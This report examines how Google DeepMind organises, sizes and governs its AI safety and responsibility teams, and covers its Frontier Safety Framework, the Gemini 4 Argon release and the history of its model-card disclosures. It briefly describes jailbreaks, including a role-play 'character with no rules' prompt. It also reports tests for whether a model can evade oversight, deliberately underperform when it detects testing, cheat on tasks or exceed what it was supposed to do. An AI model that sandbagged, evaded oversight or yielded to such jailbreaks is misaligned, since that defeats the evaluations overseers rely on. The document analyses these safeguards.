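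Hassabis has proposed something similar. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* reports that he wants a standards body within the US government to govern the companies that build the most advanced models. He compares it to FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could demand access from both Google and its competitors, so Google would not lose time to a rival with weaker reviews. It would need staff with the skills to understand the models, who would be hard to hire because the companies pay far more.

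The US government has so far chosen a weaker arrangement. According to Görgen's *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026), executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on 29 September 2026. The commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives the results or can punish a company that ignores them. A signatory could give its auditors full access this year and withdraw it the next.

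## How many people worked in these teams

Google does not publish a count of everyone who works on AI safety and responsibility. The available figures come from a speech, a spokesperson, unnamed insiders, a reply in a comment thread, and outside companies that estimate staff numbers. No team of known size had many more than 100 people, while Google DeepMind as a whole had thousands.

### Croak's centre

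*Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff* (Mickle, 2021) reports Marian Croak's announcement in May 2021 that her responsible AI team would double to 200 researchers. This implies that the team had about 100 at the time.

It is unclear whether the 100 people were all researchers. Mickle wrote of researchers, but Grant and Bass reported that Croak also managed engineers. Either way, 100 people is far more than were in the Ethical AI group that Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had led.

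Croak gave no date for reaching 200. She also said that Sundar Pichai had agreed to a bigger operating budget, but a Google representative had no more details on funding to share in Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* (2021). In Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), some former members of the team said they had seen little progress on hiring or money. Former members may not know about the latest hires, but Google could easily have answered them with a number, and there is no public evidence that the centre ever reached 200.

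### RESIN and the "hundreds" of others

People familiar with RESIN told Wired in January 2024 that it had about 30 members. Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel said that 90 percent of the team moved to Trust and Safety and 10 percent stayed, which would be about 27 and three people. Wired's sources thought that nobody had lost a job in the split. Google was also cutting jobs in Trust and Safety early that year, so Trust and Safety may not have grown despite the transfers.

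Wired added that "hundreds of additional people" in other teams worked on AI oversight at Google. It did not attribute the figure to anyone or define oversight, which could include fairness research and product testing. If "hundreds" means at least 200, RESIN made up at most 13 percent of the people doing this work. RESIN mattered more than its size suggests because its remit covered all of Google's core services.

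### Growth rates without a starting figure

Shah and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that Google DeepMind's AGI safety team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by 37 percent so far in 2024. Those increases compound to about 90 percent over roughly 20 months.

These growth rates do not show how many people worked there. A team of 10 that grew this much would have 19 members, and a team of 100 would have 190.

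When a commenter asked how large the AGI team was, the team replied that any number between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew its boundaries. The range excluded people working on present-day safety or on making models resistant to attack. The line between the AGI team and Gemini Safety was also blurry, and several projects could have belonged to both.

Dividing 30 and 50 by 1.90 gives a team of about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023, so growth of 90 percent added about 14 to 24 people. These figures are approximate because the team calculated its growth rates using one "specific but arbitrary" boundary, though it expected other boundaries to give similar rates. Shah and colleagues did not separate new hires from people who joined from elsewhere in Google, so some of the growth may have been transfers.

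The team has not published a headcount since. In February 2025 Google DeepMind was recruiting mainly engineers for the team and expected a more even mix of engineers and scientists later that year. In July 2026 Farquhar and Shah were hiring for several roles across all the team's research areas. The team is therefore probably bigger than it was in 2024, but job advertisements are weaker evidence of growth than they used to be. In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*), which means about half of new hires replaced someone who had left.

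The ratios come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff through public information. Zeki also found that Google DeepMind's research and engineering staff had grown by about 27 percent a year since 2022, compared with 97 percent at OpenAI and 152 percent at Anthropic. Nolan pointed out that the two competitors had started from a much smaller base. For example, a laboratory with 3,000 such staff growing by 27 percent adds 810 people in a year, while one with 500 growing by 152 percent adds 760.

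Zeki's figures are also a poor guide to how many people worked on safety. They do not separate safety researchers from others, and they exclude managers and non-technical staff, so they may miss some of the people who study AI's social effects.

### The AI Responsibility team

The AI Responsibility team had about 90 people in August 2026, according to DIGITIMES and to Blueprint for Free Speech, which was relaying the Wall Street Journal's report of the transfer. There is no public information on how many of them tested models for weapons risks, how many studied chatbot users, or whether the 90 included contractors.

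The 90-person team that Google decided to move out of Google DeepMind is about two to three times the size of the AGI safety team in 2024. Unless the AGI safety team has grown a great deal since, the team being moved is the larger of the two. Its 90 people are a tiny share of the company's nearly 199,000 employees, but a large part of the Google DeepMind safety and responsibility staff whose numbers are known.

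### Google DeepMind's total staff

The Information, a technology news site, put Google DeepMind's staff at about 5,600 in September 2025, up from 2,500 two years earlier. Part of that growth came from teams that Google moved into Google DeepMind, including the one behind the Gemini chatbot.

*How many employees work at DeepMind?*, by the workforce analytics company Revelio Labs, gives a lower estimate of 4,013 people in March 2026, up from 1,917 in 2023. This count and The Information's probably cover different people, because Google DeepMind is unlikely to have lost nearly 1,600 people in six months. Zeki found that it was still hiring more technical staff than it lost. Revelio may, for example, have missed staff who came from other Google teams and still list Google as their employer. The Information's figure is probably closer to the size of the unit after the reorganisations, because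 it explicitly accounts for the added teams.

Company accounts do not list safety staff separately. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the accounts of DeepMind's British company for 2019 to 2024 do not give its average number of employees either, because other Alphabet companies employ the staff. The accounts show only what those companies charged for staff, £1.01 billion in 2024. FutureSearch estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 people work for Google DeepMind in Britain, which would mean an average cost of about £500,000 to £1 million each. That estimate is too wide to help much in working out the size of the whole unit.

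The table lists the dated headcounts.

| Date | Group | People | Who gave the figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Croak's centre | About 100 | Inferred from Croak's plan to double to 200, reported by Mickle | Researchers; unclear whether it includes engineers |
| September 2023 | Google DeepMind | 2,500 | The Information | All staff |
| January 2024 | RESIN | About 30 | Unnamed sources, in Wired | Whole team before the split |
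| January 2024 | Others in AI oversight at Google | "Hundreds" | Wired | Not defined |
| August 2024 | AGI safety team | 30 to 50 | The team, in a reply to Shah and colleagues' post | AGI alignment and frontier safety; not present-day safety |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | 5,600 | The Information | All staff, including teams moved from elsewhere in Google |
| March 2026 | Google DeepMind | 4,013 | Revelio Labs | Outside estimate of all staff |
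| August 2026 | AI Responsibility team | About 90 | Wall Street Journal, relayed by Blueprint for Free Speech | Whole team before the planned transfer |

The team sizes can't be added together to get a total, because some people may be counted twice. For example, someone who worked for Croak in 2021 could have moved to Google DeepMind in 2024 and joined the AI Responsibility team by 2026.

### Safety staff as a share of Google DeepMind

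A narrow definition of safety staff might include only the AGI safety team, or 40 people if we take the middle of its 2024 range. A wider definition adds the 90 people in the AI Responsibility team, making 130. The calculation below uses The Information's total of 5,600. These numbers come from three different years, so the shares are only illustrative.

When the 90 people leave, they drop out of Google DeepMind's total as well as its safety staff, so the new total is 5,510.

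| Definition | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: AGI safety team | 40 of 5,600 = 0.71% | 40 of 5,510 = 0.73% |
| Wide: AGI safety and AI Responsibility teams | 130 of 5,600 = 2.32% | 40 of 5,510 = 0.73% |
| The same 130 people as a share of Alphabet | 130 of 199,000 = 0.07% | 130 of 199,000 = 0.07% |

Under the wide definition, safety staff fall from 2.3 percent of the laboratory to 0.7 percent, although all 130 people still work at Google and may be doing the same jobs. Under the narrow definition, the share rises slightly because the laboratory has shrunk. A critic could therefore claim that Google DeepMind had lost most of its safety staff, while Google could claim that the share working on AGI safety had risen, and both would have the arithmetic right.

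The guess that the AGI safety team had 40 people makes little difference to the size of the drop. If the team had doubled to 80 by 2026, the wide share would fall from 3.0 to 1.5 percent, again a loss of about 1.6 percentage points. The choice of total headcount matters more. With Revelio's total of 4,013, the original 130 people would make up 3.2 percent of the laboratory before the transfer, and the remaining 40 would make up 1.0 percent after it.

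Even the wide definition leaves out Gemini Safety and the engineers in other teams who work on frontier safety part of the time, so the true share before the transfer could well have been much higher than 2.3 percent.

Earlier reorganisations distorted the share too. In April 2024 the Responsible AI teams moved in from Google Research, which raised the share even if Google hired nobody. In October the Gemini app team joined, which lowered it because most of that team worked on a product. Google DeepMind's total staff grew by 124 percent between September 2023 and September 2025, so a safety team of 30 would have needed to reach 67 to keep its share. Slower growth would not necessarily have been a sign of neglect, because a laboratory that takes over a chatbot's designers does not need to add AGI safety researchers in proportion. It would need more people to test the chatbot, but there are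 no public figures on whether Google DeepMind added them.

### What a headcount cannot show

The largest gap in the record is the number of people who arrived in April 2024. Pichai announced that the Responsible AI teams were moving but did not give their size. Croak's figure of about 100 was three years old by then, and it is not known how many people had joined or left since, or whether everyone moved. The public evidence is consistent with anything from a few dozen people to about 200, so it is impossible to tell whether Google DeepMind had more responsibility staff in 2026 than it received in 2024.

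A headcount also misrepresents part-time work. Shah and Farquhar wrote in July 2026 that frontier safety work now involves many teams across Google. If 20 security engineers each spent a quarter of their time on it, they would do the work of five full-time people, but a headcount would include either all 20 or none. The AGI safety team had also advised on more than 70 pieces of outside research in two years, much of it presumably done by people not on Google's payroll.

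A larger team does not necessarily have more influence. A small group within the AGI safety team led Google's strategy on severe risks, while a much larger group of testers could lack the authority to delay a launch. Staff numbers are most useful for judging whether a team can handle its workload, but outsiders would also need to know how many models and products the team had to check.

Google could fill most of these gaps without naming anyone. It could publish the number of full-time-equivalent staff in each safety and responsibility team on the same date every year, with a short definition of each team's job. It should list new hires, departures and internal transfers separately. In the worked example, a record that 90 people had moved to Global Affairs would explain the whole fall. A figure for April 2024 would show the starting size of the teams that arrived that month.

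## Where frontier safety research ends and product responsibility begins

Any count of Google's safety staff depends on where frontier safety research ends and product responsibility begins, and the two overlap. Frontier safety research covers severe risks, such as a version of Gemini that could help someone make a biological weapon. If the same model runs an app with hundreds of millions of users, it also falls under product responsibility. The names of Google's teams don't reliably show which team does which work.

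### Safety teams under Anca Dragan

Dragan's AI Safety and Alignment organization does both frontier safety research and product responsibility work. Its Gemini Safety group trains current models to behave safely. If a parent asks Gemini how much of a painkiller to give a toddler, for example, the model should answer carefully or send the parent to a pharmacist, but it shouldn't refuse every question about medicine. When Google DeepMind announced the organization in 2024, its near-term aims included preventing bad medical advice, keeping children safe and reducing bias, all of which are product responsibility. The Voices of All in Alignment group works on conflicting values. Its methods might help Gemini respond when one user who follows a religious custom and another who condemns it both ask about it.

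The AGI Safety & Alignment team does most of the organization's frontier safety research. According to Longterm Wiki, it has subteams for mechanistic interpretability, scalable oversight and frontier safety. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out which calculations inside a model produce its answers. Scalable oversight researchers look for ways to check AI work that people can't easily judge themselves, and the team's experiments with debate are part of this work.

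### The AI Responsibility team and Trust and Safety

The AI Responsibility team also did both kinds of work before Google decided to move it to Global Affairs. It studied chatbot users and tested Gemini for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. That testing was frontier safety work under almost any definition, despite the team's name. DIGITIMES used both labels, calling it an "AI safety team" in its headline and a responsibility team in its summary.

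Helen King, who led the team, also had a part in Google's rules for severe risks. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a new version of those rules in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. King's name on the blog post suggests that Google DeepMind then treated severe risks as a shared job of its responsibility and safety leaders, though it doesn't prove that her staff wrote any of the rules.

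Trust and Safety works mostly on products. Its staff might test whether the Gemini app will write a threatening letter to someone's former partner, or look for a scammer who has opened 50 accounts to produce phishing emails. This work can also serve frontier safety, because Google lists account moderation among its possible safeguards against weapons misuse. If a user keeps asking how to make a nerve agent, the person who closes the account may spend most of the week investigating scams.

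### Who advises and who decides

A finished model goes through several internal bodies before it reaches the public. Dragan and colleagues described the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council in April 2025, and Google described the others in its February 2026 progress report.

| Body | Chair or members | Power |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | Studies the risks of AGI and recommends safety measures |
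| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King | Evaluates research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles, and advises teams |
| Launch Review forum | Google has not named them | Approves the release of models |
| Application reviews | Central risk experts and several forums | Review products that use the models |
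| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board | Advises management and the board on long-term risks and opportunities |

The Launch Review forum decides whether to approve a new Gemini model, and the councils advise. Google has not named the forum's members, so outsiders can't tell whether the people who approve a model are also responsible for its release date.

King's position is also unclear. If she moved to Global Affairs and still co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council, an executive from the policy division helps run the laboratory's internal review. If she gave up her seat, the council lost the person who knew most about the weapons tests. Google has not announced a change to either council since 2025.

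### The thresholds for severe risks

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the company's rules for severe risks. Google published the current edition, version 3.1, on 17 April 2026, after version 1.0 in May 2024, version 2.0 in February 2025 and version 3.0 in September 2025. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found that 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September.

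The main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities at which a model without safeguards could lead to severe harm along a path Google can foresee. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower and cover harm that is significant but not severe. Google also sets an alert threshold a little below each critical level so that it has warning before a model reaches it.

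| Risk | Type of level | The model reaches it when | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Tracked | It helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks with significant but not severe harm | No fixed level |
| CBRN weapons | Critical | It helps such people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Critical | It helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
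| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Critical | It can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | It understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control | No fixed level |
| Faster AI research | Critical | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate | 3 |
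| Automated AI research | Critical | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research organization, and describe how well a company protects a model's weights from theft or tampering. This protection matters because anyone who steals the weights may be able to remove the safeguards Google trained into the model. Level 2+ is RAND's level 2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It might include background checks for staff with sensitive access and a security team on call around the clock.

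For the misuse thresholds, Google measures how much a model helps compared with a world without generative AI. A fair test of the weapons threshold would compare people using Gemini with similar people using books and an ordinary search engine. Comparing them with people using another company's chatbot would understate Gemini's danger under this definition.

### The procedure

Google applies the thresholds in five steps:

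1. **Identify the risks.** Google works out which harms a model could cause on a significant or severe scale, and writes specific scenarios for them.
2. **Test the model's abilities.** Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, testers measure how close it is to each threshold. They try to give it the tools and extra computing power that a determined user might add.
3. **Add safeguards.** These include further safety training, monitoring, checks on users' identity and better protection of the weights.
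4. **Assess the remaining risk.** Testers attack the safeguards and estimate how likely they are to fail. If the model has reached a critical level, Google also writes a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable.
5. **Decide.** The "appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases the model outside the company.

Google does not say in the framework which body performs this governance function. It mentions only legal, compliance and safety reviews, and ways to escalate disputes. The Launch Review forum is the obvious candidate because it approves model releases, but Google may use a different body when a model crosses a critical level.

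The framework also lets Google consider other companies' models when it judges the remaining risk of misuse. Suppose Gemini reaches the critical level for weapons, and a competitor already sells a model with the same ability and weak safeguards. Google can then argue that releasing Gemini adds little danger, because anyone Gemini refuses could use the other model. This reasoning is sound for one release, but if every company follows it, the one with the weakest safeguards lowers the standard for all of them. Google partly concedes this, writing that some of its measures will do little good unless the whole industry adopts them.

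The rules for use inside Google depend on the risk. For misuse, Google requires safeguards in the model only before outside release, because it thinks background checks and access limits are enough to address the risk from its own staff. For AI research and loss of control, it also requires a review before high-risk internal use. This makes sense because a model that works against its developers could do so before any customer sees it.

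### Gemini 4 Argon from training to release

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. The company has not published which team did each job, so some of the roles below are inferences from the teams' usual work.

Engineers at Google DeepMind trained the model, and Gemini Safety would have handled much of its safety training. Testers then checked it against Google's ordinary policies on subjects such as child safety and medical information.

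The tests for severe risks were in addition to these. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. In the weapons tests, Google also considered whether Argon could tell that it was being tested and deliberately underperform, because a model that hid its abilities would look safer than it was. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Models had automated parts of it, but people were still involved.

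The AI Responsibility team normally ran the weapons tests. Google had planned to move the team in early September, about a month before Argon came out, so the testers may have started work on Argon in one division and finished in another. The AGI safety team's Frontier Safety group probably ran other tests for dangerous abilities.

Google also used independent testers to assess Argon's weapons, cyberattack and manipulation risks. A year earlier, it had given the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to Gemini 3 and obtained assessments of the model from Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others. Outside testers can contradict Google's own results, but they have no vote on whether a model is released. As of February 2026, the Launch Review forum made that decision.

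*Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google first gave Argon to a select group of cybersecurity defenders, who could use it without the usual guardrails through the Fairwind Program. Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Security teams need a model that will look for such weaknesses, but a criminal could use the same ability to attack the hospitals. Under the framework, Google can count a small, private release as less risky than a public one.

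Google also conducts a separate application review of each of its products that uses a new model. After release, it monitors use and can act against accounts that break the rules. What it learns can lead to a reassessment of the remaining risk.

Soon afterwards, on 10 November, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers could all use the next model, Carbon. Under the framework, versions that get their basic abilities from the same training run count as one model. If Carbon came from Argon's run, Google needed to repeat the full assessment only if Carbon was meaningfully more capable and the increase could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. If Carbon came from a new run and was one of Google's most capable models, it needed its own full assessment.

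### Help with a biological weapon

Weapons are the clearest case of frontier safety work, but even there the boundary depends on the scale of harm. If someone asks Gemini how to poison a neighbour, the answer could kill one person, and Google's ordinary policy on dangerous content applies. If Gemini could guide someone with little money or training through making a disease agent that might kill thousands, it would be at or near the critical level for weapons.

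The new tracked level, between the two, covers attacks that could do significant but not severe harm, so Google now has to watch for some dangers that earlier editions of the framework left to its general safety practices. The same refusal training and filters can help against all three, but the tests differ. A tester can check the poisoning question by reading a few answers, while specialists judging the weapons threshold have to decide which steps are hardest for an amateur and whether the model really helps with them.

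The AI Responsibility team's weapons testing would still be frontier safety work in Global Affairs, because the subject of the tests is the same.

### A chatbot's psychological effect on its users

Suppose a lonely teenager talks to the Gemini app for six hours a night and stops seeing friends. Nobody is misusing the model, and the harm builds up slowly in one person's life. The framework's threshold for manipulation doesn't cover this, because it concerns misuse that does large-scale harm in high-stakes situations. The AI Responsibility team also studied this kind of harm, but addressing it is mostly a product responsibility.

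A different use of the same persuasive ability could reach the critical level, such as a government using Gemini to befriend millions of voters and change how they vote. Researchers might use similar experiments for both cases, such as measuring how much people's opinions change after a week of conversations, so one team could reasonably study both.

The framework focuses on misuse, which leaves a gap around harm from ordinary use. Such harm can reach a very large scale with no attacker involved. If, hypothetically, one in a thousand of the Gemini app's 950 million monthly users became seriously dependent on it, that would be about 950,000 people. Google does work on this in other ways. It reported that Gemini 3 was less sycophantic in its tests, and that its staff study relationships with AI and users' mental wellbeing. But Google has not published a threshold at which these harms would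 require it to stop a release.

### A trick that defeats safeguards

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a user might ask Gemini to play a character who has no rules. The same technique might produce a crude joke or help with a cyberattack, so it is hard to assign to either frontier safety research or product responsibility until someone knows what it can make the model do.

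Google has been inconsistent in how it classifies work on resistance to attack. In 2024 the AGI safety team excluded people who did this work from its headcount, which suggests that it considered this a separate job. In the Argon report, however, Google placed jailbreaks under frontier safety. It assessed both how severe jailbreaks were and how well the model resisted them, and tested separately for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological harm.

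Both choices are defensible. Making a model hard to trick protects against both minor and severe misuse. But once a model has dangerous abilities, its safety depends heavily on whether its safeguards work. Google's safety case for a model that could help make a weapon might rest on evidence that the model nearly always refuses to help and that attackers can rarely get around the refusals. A single reliable jailbreak could undermine that case.

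The worst arrangement would be for two teams to keep separate lists of ways around a model's safeguards. A tester in Trust and Safety who finds a new way to get insults out of Gemini has little reason to try it on questions about pathogens, so someone who tests weapons risks should hear about it the same day. The transfer to Global Affairs could help if the weapons testers now work more closely with Trust and Safety, although the engineers who have to fix the weakness are still in Google DeepMind.

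### Unfair treatment of a group

Suppose an employer asks Gemini to score job applications, and it gives slightly lower scores to people whose names are common in one ethnic group. No single score would look wrong, so a tester would have to submit thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the name, then compare the average scores.

This kind of harm falls under product responsibility, and the framework has no threshold for it. Google handles it under its AI Principles and ordinary launch reviews. The former Responsible AI teams, Dragan's organization, and Trust and Safety could all work on it.

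Several teams could therefore handle fairness, but there is no published level of bias that would stop a release. The reason is that people disagree about what counts as fair, and a single limit for every product would often make no sense. Scoring job applicants requires a much stricter standard than suggesting birthday presents. But a researcher who finds unfair scores has to persuade someone that they matter, without the kind of rule that applies when a test result crosses a weapons threshold.

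### Whether joining the two fields helps both

Dragan argued in 2024 that "addressing present-day concerns and catastrophic risks are not mutually exclusive". She said that the technical fixes often overlap, and that long-term work improves the present and vice versa. A year later, she and colleagues wrote that studying present-day harms helps them understand severe ones. Arthur Conmy's work with Gemini Safety is good evidence for her view, because engineering he did for minor policy violations later helped with the probes for cyberattacks.

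Joining the fields also has a drawback for frontier safety. Rohin Shah conceded that urgent matters push AGI safety aside to some degree. If the Gemini app gives bad medical advice today, users complain and journalists write about it. A danger that might appear in a model two years from now affects no users yet, so managers can keep putting off work on it.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell have worried about the opposite. In March 2023, they and their co-authors on the *Stochastic Parrots* paper responded to an open letter that called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They argued that attention to hypothetical future dangers distracts from harm companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers. They were writing about public debate, but the argument also applies inside a company, where a researcher who says a model might help kill thousands of people will usually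 get a meeting before one who says it scores some job applicants two points too low.

Frontier safety research and product responsibility can share tools and still compete for engineers' time. If Google DeepMind has room for only three safety changes to a model and staff propose four, one each for weapons, jailbreaks, flattery and unfair scores, someone has to choose which to drop. A manager worried about the worst possible outcome might drop the fix for unfair scores, while one worried about next week's headlines might keep it and postpone some of the work on weapons.

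Shah and Farquhar admit that they were probably late to useful work on present systems, which suggests that frontier safety can also take attention from current harms. But no fairness researcher who moved to Google DeepMind in 2024 has publicly described how the move affected their work, so it isn't known whether frontier safety displaced that work.

Dragan is probably right about the tools, and the fears about competition are reasonable. But separating the teams would not end the competition, because the same engineers would still have to make every change to Gemini. Fairness researchers in another building would still wait for those engineers, and might hear later when priorities changed. Google could do more for both fields by reserving some training time and engineers for each, wherever the researchers work.

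### What moved in 2024 and 2026

In 2024, Google brought Gemini Safety, the AGI safety team and the fairness researchers from Google Research together in Google DeepMind, but the evaluation of finished products stayed outside it. In May of that year, Google also published the first Frontier Safety Framework, which set separate written rules for severe risks. The rules for frontier safety and responsibility work therefore became more distinct even as the reorganization brought the staff closer together.

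In April 2026 Google moved this boundary by adding tracked levels, which extended its Frontier Safety Framework to harm that is less than severe, at least for weapons and loss of control. Google also brought misalignment fully into the framework. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* of November 2025 had still described Google's approach to that risk as exploratory.

The planned transfer in September 2026 separated the people again, but did not divide them by field. Weapons testing, which is frontier safety, was due to go to Global Affairs along with the research on chatbot users, which is mostly product responsibility. Gemini Safety, whose work is also mostly product responsibility, appears to have stayed in Google DeepMind with the AGI safety team. The split comes closer to separating those who test and study models from those who train them, though the AGI safety team does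 some of both.

King helped announce the 2025 framework, but Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach to Argon's safety without her in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. This is a small sign of who now speaks for the laboratory on severe risks, but it proves little about who did the testing, because companies choose the names on blog posts for many reasons.

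## Whether the moves changed what Google released and disclosed

If it matters where Google puts its safety teams, the effects should eventually appear in things outsiders can check, such as whether Google publishes safety documents with a model, which severe-risk tests those documents report, and who outside Google gets to test the model first. Most of the evidence comes from models released after the first moves, because there is little from before them to compare. Google opened Bard, its first widely available chatbot, only a month before the April 2023 merger, and published no rules for severe risks until May 2024.

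### The missing Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards in 2018, when Mitchell and Gebru led Google's Ethical AI group.

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists promises that Google appeared to have broken. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art, covering safety tests, important limitations, effects such as bias, and the results of deliberate attacks on the model. It accepted a similar G7 code that October. In Seoul in May 2024, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to be open about its safety evaluations and to explain how governments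 and other outsiders were involved in them, if at all. It could withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit.

The dispute lasted five months:

- 2 April: A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".
- 3 April: Gemini's head of product told TechCrunch that there was no card because Google considered the model an "experimental" release, according to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI.
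- 9 April: Fortune published its story. Google had not answered when asked whether British or American government testers had seen the model.
- 16 April: Google published a six-page card that did not mention outside testing. It now called the model a "Preview".
- 28 April: Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. It reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them, according to TIME.
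- 29 August: PauseAI published an open letter from 60 British lawmakers, who accused Google DeepMind of violating its safety commitments, as Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported.

Google DeepMind had already told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", according to *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*. It told TIME that it had shared the model with outside experts, including Apollo Research and Dreadnode, and with the UK AI Security Institute, though the institute received it only after the release.

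The "experimental" defence is weak because Google was advertising the model as its most capable yet, and the public could use it. In a later version of the card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google also renamed the model from "Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)", so by Google's own labels, the model it documented on 16 April was the one it had released on 25 March.

The wording of Google's promises gives it a better defence. The passages that Nolan and Kahn quoted set no deadline, so a report published 22 days after the model's release could still satisfy them. But people who used the model in those three weeks had no report to consult. Google's failure to name its testers until August is also hard to reconcile with its Seoul promise about outsiders.

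The delay also raised doubt about whether Google had finished its severe-risk tests by 25 March, since the results did not appear until 28 April. Google may have finished the tests by then and taken a month to write and approve the document.

### Safety documents for later models

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (April 2025) outlined plans for one detailed technical report per family of models, after their general release, and separate reports on dangerous abilities at regular intervals. This left a loophole, because Google could let the public use a "preview" for months before it had to publish the full report. Google did later publish the technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), which said that the new models had kept their safety scores while becoming much more helpful.

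Google documented its next models promptly. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated 1 August, the day the model was released and four weeks before the lawmakers' letter. When Gemini 3 Pro came out that November, Google published both a card and a separate report on severe risks. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google says the card contains more essential information than earlier ones.

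In the severe-risk report, Google explained that it had chosen its weapons scenarios using public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement. It admitted that its estimates of harm were highly uncertain because there were so few past cases. Google published its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) in February 2026, the same month it released the model, although it still called the model a preview. By then, Google no longer withheld documentation because a model was labelled unfinished.

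Google released Gemini 4 Argon in two stages. On 30 September 2026 only selected users had access, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026) reported that Google was delaying wider access until it had run more safety and performance tests. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced the general release on 13 October, and Dragan and Popa published their post about the model's safety the same day.

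| Model | Public release | Safety documents | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Six-page card, then a 17-page document with test results | 22 and 34 days late |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | Card | Same day |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Card and separate severe-risk report | With the launch |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Card | Same month |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | Safety and security report of more than 90 pages | Same month |

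The Argon report is more than five times as long as the Gemini 2.5 Pro document, with about 12 pages on weapons and 15 on manipulation. It also examines whether Argon cheated on tasks or went beyond what it was supposed to do, and lists the key assumptions behind its conclusions about loss of control, giving outsiders specific claims to dispute. Its threshold tests for loss of control have no section on independent testing, unlike its chapters on misuse. This is a notable gap because a company's own staff may find it hard to judge whether they could lose control of their model.

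The Argon report covers only one model, and even a long report can leave out an awkward result. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, announced a successor on 28 October and called it Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Readers can judge whether the practice has lasted by checking if Google publishes Carbon's results on cyberattacks in as much detail as Argon's.

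### Outside testers and outside grades

Access for outside testers followed a similar pattern. According to Nolan and Kahn, Google had given the UK institute earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate, but gave it Gemini 2.5 Pro late. The institute then got early access to Gemini 3. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced an expanded partnership with the institute.

"Early access" could mean two days or two months. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) is more precise, recording who tested a model, for which risks, and for how long. For one competitor's model, it listed at least nine outside testers, with the longest continuous access lasting between two and three weeks. For Gemini 3, Google named the UK institute and three companies and added "and more", so comparing the number of names would be unfair, and comparing the length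 of access would be more useful.

This indicator is part of the AI Safety Index, probably the best-known outside rating of AI companies. Independent experts grade each company on its risk assessment, current harms, safety framework, plans for existential risk, governance and openness. Google DeepMind got a C-minus in July 2025 and a C that December, behind Anthropic and OpenAI both times.

In July, for example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Google's reporting on biological and chemical risks for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed, with numerical results and some human comparisons. It rated Anthropic's reporting on Claude 4 Opus as highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations, and found no such tests for DeepSeek's R1.

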